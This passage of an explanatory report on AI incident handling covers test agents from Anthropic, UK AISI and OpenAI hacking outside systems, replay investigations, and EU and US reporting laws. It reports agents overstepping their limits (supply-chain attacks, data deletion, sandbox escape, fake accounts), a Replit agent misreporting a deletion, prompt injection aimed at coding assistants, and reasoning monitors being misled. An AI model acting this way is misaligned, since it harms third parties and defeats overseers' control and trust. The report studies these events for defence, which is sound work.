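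A company doesn't have to wait for a standard to record an incident in detail. If the retailer records the review, the emails, the model version, the affected customers and the time of each event, an analyst can later classify the incident under any of these schemes or a future one. Nobody will be able to recover the cause a year later from the label "privacy incident" alone.

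## What if there is no attacker?

In 2026, several AI models broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests, although nobody had asked them to attack those organisations. The intrusions were real, but each came from a safety test that had gone wrong.

Most failures without an attacker are simpler. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using it to build an app. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored it. Replit responded by separating its users' development databases from their live ones, an ordinary technical control that makes a repeat much less likely. The damage was confined to a project the agent was allowed to work on, and the owner noticed it at once. The 2026 incidents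 harmed or threatened people who had no connection with the AI system, and it is harder to say how to prevent another.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents involving its Claude models. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

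| Model | What led it astray | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials it found in the exercise gave it internet access | Published a malicious software package, then used a key leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security vendor's live database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
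| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into unrelated systems on the same network | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command to abort the task didn't work | Gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |

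Anthropic found all four incidents by searching old records. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and announced three incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That search missed some transcripts, so the January case involving Opus 4.6 emerged only in August. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic notified the affected parties, hardened its test environments, added monitoring and set new requirements for outside partners. It also gave METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to transcripts and staff for its own investigation.

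Anthropic's view of the cause changed between July and September. At first it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were part of a simulation. After further analysis, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased towards whatever let the model continue, and that the models had been reckless. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on its written reasoning.

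### The UK AI Security Institute's case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught its own incident sooner. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. In this case, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet, and that the models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties.

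In the most serious of these, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model also tried to manipulate other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

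Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In August, Anthropic told Axios that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about testing capable agents safely. Its October assessment was harsher on the model. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises the model's conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty.

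Meta and Google have had similar incidents, covered in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### What happened when investigators replayed the tests

To find out why the models behaved this way, both organisations replayed the saved sessions. They stopped a session at a chosen point, changed some of the information in it and let the model continue with simulated tools. If the behaviour changed, that information had probably influenced it.

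AISI edited the summary that a system gives a model when a long task outgrows its context window. The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it continued the attack in every observed sample, even with 16 edits. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this experiment also attacked frequently in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

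Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor way to tell whether it is safe to put back into service. A responder needs to see how it behaves in the middle of a long task.

Anthropic's replays of its own incidents suggest that the models went wrong for different reasons, although the victims' logs might have looked much alike.

| Model | Change to the replay | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It acknowledged this more often but was no less likely to act outside the test |
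| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Activity against the real company fell from about 69% to 23% of replays, nearly all of it read-only |
| Internal research model | Offered a way to abandon a broken task without penalty | It gave up within four turns every time, if the offer came when its target disappeared |

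Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated the attack as permitted, so a clear list of authorised targets might have prevented it. The internal model seems to have needed a way to end the task. Mythos 5 is the most troubling of the three because the evidence changed what it wrote much more than what it did. When Anthropic showed the tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies classified 79% as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

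A weakness of these experiments is that a replay usually starts after the model has begun to misbehave, so it may partly measure the model's tendency to continue. Anthropic found such a tendency when it inserted a message restating the scope of the task. Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time if three turns had passed since the reminder.

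Both organisations also built simulated scenarios to measure how common the conduct is. Their figures differ greatly for the newer models.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

The results differ partly because Anthropic counted faking an identity and deceiving a person, which AISI treated as earlier stages of an attack. Anthropic also warns that its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. Both sets of results suggest that Mythos 5 is the worst of these models, but neither gives a rate that a company could apply to its own agents.

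Even a rate of zero can be misleading. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that it mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. Newer Claude models usually reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. They also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend), so AISI can't tell how much of their improvement would carry over to situations they believed were real.

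### Does NIST's definition apply?

For the victims, these events clearly count as cybersecurity incidents, because unauthorised access to their information is enough. Opus 4.7 downloaded one company's user data and deleted records, so that company had an incident even though the intruder was a stray test agent and not a criminal. The open-source maintainer's case qualifies more narrowly, as an imminent threat to the integrity of the project.

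A victim could follow SP 800-61r3 without knowing that an AI was involved. It would close the entry point, replace the exposed credentials and restore the deleted records. The recommendation to determine who the attackers were would be harder to follow. Four separate test runs had reached the company that Opus 4.7 entered, and the model found accounts there with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. An investigator could easily have mistaken this activity for the work of a coordinated group.

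The definition fits the developer's side less well. Anthropic lost no data and its systems stayed up, so the event would qualify as an incident only if it violated law or policy. An agent that reaches the internet from a supposedly isolated test has probably breached a security policy, but AISI had allowed internet access, so the breach there was what the models did with that access. An organisation that tests agents should therefore write down which outside systems they may contact and what they may do there. Otherwise the staff watching the test may have no rule to cite when an agent starts creating fake accounts.

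Some harmful conduct by agents falls outside the definition. In its research on agents, Anthropic cites MJ Rathbun, an autonomous OpenClaw agent. After a volunteer maintainer rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to change their mind. No information was stolen or altered and no service went down, so a security team would have little reason to open a case.

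### Who plays the adversary in ATLAS?

ATLAS is designed for cases where an adversary attacks an AI system, but in most of these incidents the AI system attacked ordinary databases and accounts. ATT&CK better describes what happened to the victims because it includes techniques for stolen credentials and compromised software packages.

The prompt injection in AISI's case is an exception. Its targets were AI coding assistants, so it fits ATLAS well if the analyst puts Mythos 5 in the adversary's role. The labels would describe the steps accurately, but a reader who saw only the labels would assume that a person had chosen the target and would benefit from the attack, when the testers wanted neither that target nor any benefit from attacking it. The record needs a separate field stating that an AI agent acted outside its instructions, similar to the autonomy field that Guru and colleagues found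 missing from ATT&CK.

Treating the tester as the adversary would be worse, because it would make Anthropic's incidents look like misuse and direct attention to the person who wrote the prompt, even though the investigators' most important findings concern the model.

### Which labels fit?

AI incident taxonomies can describe these events, though their categories divide them oddly. MIT's causal taxonomy would classify the entity as AI. It would classify the timing of Anthropic's four incidents as "before deployment" because they happened in pre-release tests, even though they affected live systems. Intent is harder to classify because Mythos 5 meant to publish the package but wrote that nobody real would be affected.

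The Opus 4.7 case would probably be an incident under the OECD's definition because records were lost, and AISI's case would probably be a hazard because the attack failed. The AI Incident Database could list both as incidents. Anyone who counts only completed harm would therefore leave out AISI's case, which involved the most deliberate deception.

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of failure modes in agentic systems that is closer to what an engineer needs. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from older ones that agents make worse. In this incident, "insufficient isolation" describes the open internet connection, and "excessive agency" describes an agent with more freedom to act than its task required. Another category covers agents that put their objective ahead of safety, which is close to what Anthropic means by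 recklessness. The incident therefore fits both security and safety categories, and a team that stops at the first match will fix only part of the problem.

Work on loss of control uses a stricter definition of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues quote California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, which counts loss of control as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its own developer to bypass controls, provided this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. None of the five cases seems to qualify. Nobody was hurt, and Mythos 5's fake accounts deceived a software maintainer, not Anthropic. Anthropic also found that the models in its incidents never pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done.

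Calling these cases "loss of control" without qualification would therefore blur a useful distinction between an agent that breaks rules to finish its task and one that works against its overseers. But a scheme that starts only at bodily injury would miss the warning signs that come before it. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), starts earlier. It maps behaviour that Anthropic reported in an earlier model onto a framework for monitoring loss-of-control risk. During training, for example, the model once reasoned about how to disguise its actions from the software grading it. A company could use such indicators to classify near misses, which currently have no obvious place in its incident register.

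### Investigating an agent's reasons

Security investigators normally focus on what an intruder did and treat motive as secondary. With an AI agent, the right fix depends on why it acted as it did. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose three groups of possible causes. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from its surroundings, such as the prompt, the tools and any injected text. Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent understood or reasoned about its task.

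All three contributed to Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident. The open connection and the prompt's false statement about internet access were contextual factors, the model's explaining away of evidence was cognitive, and its tendency to reason that way presumably came from training. Ezell and colleagues say investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. The logs should include the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. AISI had the full chain of thought, but many deployers see only a summary or nothing.

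The chain of thought is valuable but can't establish what a model actually believed. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at various points whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

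Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the model's internal activity. In 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning called the environment simulated, one tool's description suggested that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent things. An investigator should give most weight to what changes the model's behaviour in replays, and treat its explanations as leads to check.

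The same caution applies to automated monitors that read a model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's references to a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But in the internal research model's case, the monitor caught the attack only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. A team would do well to run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it.

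### Containing a disposition

Isolating a hacked server protects the rest of the network if the intruder hasn't spread. But if an AI agent misbehaves because of a disposition, meaning a tendency built into the model's weights, shutting down that agent leaves the same disposition in every other copy of the model. Another copy could misbehave in a similar situation, such as a task that can't be finished by permitted means, even if it never communicated with the first or received the same malicious text.

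Containment then has to cover every deployment where that situation could arise. The provider can add blocking software, restrict the model's use in long unsupervised tasks or withdraw it. A deployer can remove its agents' internet access and credentials and give them a way to report that a task is impossible. Anthropic estimates that the blocking safeguard in its coding product would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, possibly because that attack closely resembled a normal exercise.

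How widely to apply such measures depends on where else the disposition might appear. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack, but its own tests give some reason for caution. Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59% of runs on simulated tasks, such as software and data engineering, that it could not finish without crossing a boundary.

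Restoring an earlier version, the usual fallback, could make things worse. In those tests, the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape in 70% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 56%, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. A deployer would have done better to move to a newer model than to roll back, but could only have known this by testing for this behaviour.

Waiting for an agent to correct itself is no safer. The internal research model stopped after recognising a real company, but when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic doesn't know how closely the model's successive decisions are related. If each further block of ten actions offered an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions (1 − 0.945²⁰). If the decisions are closely related, as they may well be for a model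 that has settled on an explanation, it could continue indefinitely.

Root-cause analysis has to examine the model's training, where there may be no single fault to remove. Anthropic searched the training records of several models and found no definitive cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation. Many of these episodes came from flawed computer-use tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. Their resemblance to the incidents is suspicious, but milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on. In a separate test, more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. The developer can therefore treat the problem without knowing its cause, but can't close the investigation as a security team would after finding an unpatched server.

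### Should security teams own these events?

The case for giving these incidents to security teams is strong. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, had described OpenAI's escape as more about containment than about an attacker. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar draws the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents, that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation works whatever the model's reasons are, so nobody has to resolve a dispute about its beliefs first. Security teams also have staff on call and practice in notifying victims, and at AISI the security team noticed that something was wrong.

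The argument for a separate safety process is that a security team can fix its part of the problem without changing the model's disposition. Anthropic's first account in July shows how easily this can happen. If the company had stopped at that account's explanation, "operational failure", it would have closed the connection but might have learned nothing about Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The follow-up took weeks of replays and access to training records, which few security teams have the skills or authority to arrange. A safety process can also apply when no boundary has been crossed. IST notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review for an earlier model before wider use inside the company.

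Separate processes also have drawbacks. Two teams may preserve different evidence or give the victim conflicting accounts. A safety team that wants to watch the model for longer may delay a shutdown that a security team would order immediately.

AISI divided the work sensibly. It hardened its systems and monitoring while a separate group investigated the model's alignment, and it gave METR access for an independent review. In other organisations, a security lead should have the authority to stop the agent and notify victims without waiting for an explanation of its behaviour. The safety team should have the authority to keep the case open after the network is secure, and to restrict the model elsewhere in the meantime. If the company only rents its model, the safety team's authority is of little use unless the provider has agreed to investigate.

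## Which AI incidents must be reported, and how soon?

SP 800-61r3 recommends that organisations follow the notification laws that apply to them, but doesn't list them. Many of the laws that matter for AI are new. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

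Older laws can apply too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers leaks of personal data, and its NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity in important sectors. The US equivalent of NIS2's reporting rules is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA).

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
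| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | In force, but binds almost nobody yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | In force |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | In force |
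| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| GDPR | Organisations that control the use of personal data | Data protection authority | 72 hours | In force |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | National response team or authority | 24 hours | In force through national laws |
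| CIRCIA | Critical-infrastructure organisations | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Final rule pending |

The first four rows will rarely apply to a company that only rents a model, like the retailer with the help-desk assistant. Such a company's legal duties after an AI incident come mostly from laws that don't mention AI.

### High-risk systems in the EU

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a "serious incident" to the authority of the country where it happened. High-risk systems include tools for screening job applicants and for running power grids. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption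 of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

Article 73 also affects containment. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the cause. Disabling an email tool would probably be allowed, but retraining the model or purging its memory might not be. This is another reason to copy everything first.

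It is hard to tell whether these reporting rules apply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists the article's start date as 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed other parts of the Act. The postponement covers only Chapter III, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes, and Article 73 is in a different chapter.

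But Chapter III contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The amended Article 111 also exempts most systems that reach the market before those dates, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Read together, these provisions leave Article 73 in force but applicable to hardly any providers. A provider whose system contributed to a death would still be wise to take legal advice before deciding not to report it, because the amendment does not explicitly postpone Article 73.

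Deployers have a related duty to tell the provider about serious incidents, but it takes effect later because it is in Chapter III. Until then, a provider may have to rely on its contracts with deployers to learn of these incidents.

The amendment also changed where some reports go. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office then informs the national authority.

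In September 2025, the European Commission published a reporting template and draft guidance on Article 73. The guidance gives practical examples and explains how the reporting duty relates to other laws. Clarification was needed because DLA Piper (2025) found many terms in the definition of a serious incident undefined or vague. The draft doesn't cover the separate duty for general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

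### Developers of the most capable models

That separate duty is in Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, so the duty falls on a few large developers. They must track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The AI Office gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

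The Act sets no number of days for these reports. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, does. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the time limits in the matching template:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
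- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five-day item covers stolen model weights, which have no category in the Act's own definition.

The Act doesn't mention near misses, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds three mentions in the code. Signatories must consider near misses when identifying risks, and a near miss can require them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. They don't have to report each one to the AI Office.

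California's SB 53 is narrower. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a frontier developer must report: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury, harmful loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer. The 2026 test incidents showed that the criteria for the last two are hard to meet. If someone stole a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report the theft within five days under the EU code, but would not have to report it under SB 53's provision on access to weights.

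Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police.

New York's final RAISE Act uses California's definition, which is considerably wider than the one in an earlier version of the Act. That version covered only incidents tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. New York requires a report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. From January, the longer deadline will be of little practical use to a developer covered by both laws.

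### When a general law applies

GDPR is the law an AI incident is most likely to trigger. If the retailer's assistant emails the order histories of customers in the EU to a stranger, that is a personal data breach. The retailer has 72 hours from becoming aware of it to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to customers is high, the retailer must tell them as well. It can give the authority details in stages, so it can notify before it knows whether a planted review or a bad system prompt caused the leak. An outside company that processes the data for the retailer, which may include the model's provider, must tell the retailer about a breach without undue delay.

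NIS2 covers sectors such as energy, health, transport and cloud computing. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month after that. The early warning is short and mainly has to state whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. For an AI system, deciding whether the act was malicious may be the hardest part of the investigation.

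In the United States, CIRCIA will require covered organisations to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a qualifying incident occurred. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the final rule had been under White House review since 1 October. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

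Most of these deadlines run from when the organisation learns of the incident, which may be before its monitoring software detects it. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents. A customer's complaint to the help desk could start a 72-hour deadline, so the staff who read complaints need to know whom to call.

### How the definitions differ

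| Law | What counts | Does a near miss count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Death or injury from tampering with weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | Only for deception |
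| GDPR | Loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data | No, but actual harm to people isn't necessary |
| NIS2 | A compromise of data or services that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Voluntary reports only |
| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident, such as a major loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | No |

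CIRCIA's definition of an incident is narrower than the one SP 800-61r3 uses, because it leaves out occurrences that only imminently jeopardise a system. A team could therefore correctly declare an incident under the NIST guide and have nothing to report to CISA.

Infringement of fundamental rights could be the broadest of the AI Act's four categories of reportable harm, because it is the only one that doesn't require the harm to be serious. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so on a literal reading, even a modest data leak would have to be reported if a malfunctioning AI system caused it.

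Four invented events, all in the EU, show how the cybersecurity and AI laws can diverge.

An attacker floods a large hospital's appointment assistant with requests, and booking stops for two days. The hospital would report this under NIS2 as a severe disruption of its service. The AI Act wouldn't require a report, because the disruption was reversible and no patient suffered serious harm.

If a general-purpose chatbot running on a model with systemic risk tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine and the user dies, the model's provider would have to report a serious incident to the AI Office. The code sets a ten-day limit for that report. NIS2 wouldn't apply, because nobody compromised any data or service.

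Suppose a prompt injection takes over an agent at a power company, and the agent damages a substation beyond repair, leaving a region without power. The power company must give a NIS2 warning within 24 hours. If the underlying model has systemic risk, its provider must also report to the AI Office within two days under the code. The provider is a separate company and may not know its model was involved until the power company tells it.

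Finally, the retailer's assistant gives customers a refund policy that does not exist, and several lose small sums by relying on it. Neither kind of law requires a report. The customers may have a claim under consumer law, but no regulator learns of the fault unless somebody reports it voluntarily.

None of the four would clearly be reportable under SB 53 if it happened in California, not even the death.

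### Reporting a vulnerability

A vulnerability report describes a weakness that someone could exploit, while an incident report describes something that has happened. PromptArmor's message to Slack about Slack's assistant, for example, was a vulnerability report.

Vulnerability reports and incident reports need different handling. A vulnerability report normally goes first to whoever can fix the product and stays confidential for a while, because publishing it early would help attackers. Delaying an incident report can leave victims unable to protect themselves. The retailer might therefore notify its data protection authority within three days, and its customers soon after, but tell only the assistant's supplier exactly how the injected text worked.

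The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires some vulnerability reports. Under Article 14, manufacturers of software and connected devices must report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. A researcher's demonstration wouldn't trigger this duty, because no malicious attacker has used the flaw. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available. For prompt injection, that measure could be a limit on what an assistant can do. Severe security incidents affecting the product must be reported on a similar timetable. Prighter's *Chapter 8 (Art. 66* confirms that Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the Act applies.

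### Where voluntary reports go

A company with no legal duty can still choose to report, and the channels do very different things with what they receive.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University passes vulnerability reports to the affected suppliers, helps them coordinate a fix and then publishes an advisory. By default, it publishes 45 days after first contacting the supplier, whether or not a fix exists, which gives the supplier a reason to answer. It is the right channel when several products share a flaw or a supplier ignores the person who reported it, but it is less suitable for a company that needs immediate help with a leak.

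MITRE's AI Incident Sharing accepts reports of AI incidents from any organisation, removes identifying details and shares them only with a trusted group of contributors, not the public. The retailer could report the planted review there, and other companies could check their own assistants for the same attack without learning whose customers were harmed.

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) do something similar for individual industries, such as banks, hospitals and utilities. Members exchange warnings and technical details under rules on who may pass them on. This helps because members tend to use the same suppliers, so a faulty assistant at one bank may well be running at another. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC devoted to AI.

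The AI Incident Database publishes submissions that its editors accept, but nobody there investigates the fault or privately warns affected companies. It suits journalists, researchers and members of the public better than a company that is still investigating, although a company can add its own account once the incident is public.

CISA also accepts voluntary reports and may be able to protect them from public disclosure. Mascellino describes a form that CISA introduced in November 2026. It has questions on whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and on the observed activity in ATT&CK terms. A team that has labelled a prompt injection with ATLAS would have to translate the label into ATT&CK terms. A model failure that involved no attacker fits none of the four incident types well.

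Companies' willingness to share information also depends on legal protection. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that associations of infrastructure operators urge Congress to renew the main US law on sharing threat information for another ten years.

### What companies have filed so far

Very little is public about reports under the AI laws, and the known examples all concern OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its part five days later (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re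 Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the EU's Act but that similar ones in future may not be. OpenAI did disclose the incident to the AI Office.

In the second example, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a dormant German wiki in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report. Hennis doubts that the law required one, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and filling a wiki with agents' chatter falls far short of serious property damage. The code may have made filing easier, since its signatories agree that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

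The Commission hasn't disclosed when the report arrived or which article it came under, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard. It hasn't published the contents either, and its spokesperson said only that providers have to be precise about the measures they intend to take. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) observes that the code's deadlines don't cover this kind of event.

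In a third case, however, OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

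Three cases from one developer can't show how often companies comply, but they suggest that the threshold is unclear even to a company with many lawyers, because OpenAI reported an event that arguably didn't qualify and left another unreported. California should provide the first real numbers, since SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027.

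### One clock or several?

Businesses have long complained about overlapping reporting duties. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one incident at a US utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Many comments on the CIRCIA proposal asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal rules. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), industry also objected that the rule could produce too many low-impact reports.

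The reporting burden is probably heavier for an AI incident. The few people who can interpret an assistant's logs must also preserve evidence before it disappears, and each form takes time from that work. Early reports can also contradict each other. If the power company tells one authority on the first day that it suspects an attacker, and tells another on the third day that it suspects a faulty model, a lawyer will later have to explain the difference, even if both statements were honest.

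The requirements differ for good reasons, though. A national response team needs to hear about a spreading attack within hours so it can warn others. A regulator studying whether a model contributed to a death gains little from a guess made on the first day. A data protection authority looks after the people whose records leaked, while the AI Office must consider every other product that uses the same model. A single definition broad enough for all of them would produce many useless reports, and a narrow one would miss incidents that only one authority cares about.

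The case for merging reporting requirements is much stronger for the paperwork than for the thresholds. Authorities could share one form, one place to send it and one starting point for their deadlines without agreeing on what counts as serious. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for several EU laws and a longer GDPR deadline of 96 hours, but White & Case noted in August 2026 that the GDPR and NIS2 changes were still under negotiation. SB 53 lets California accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), US National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says officials have paid a lot of attention to fitting CIRCIA into existing requirements.

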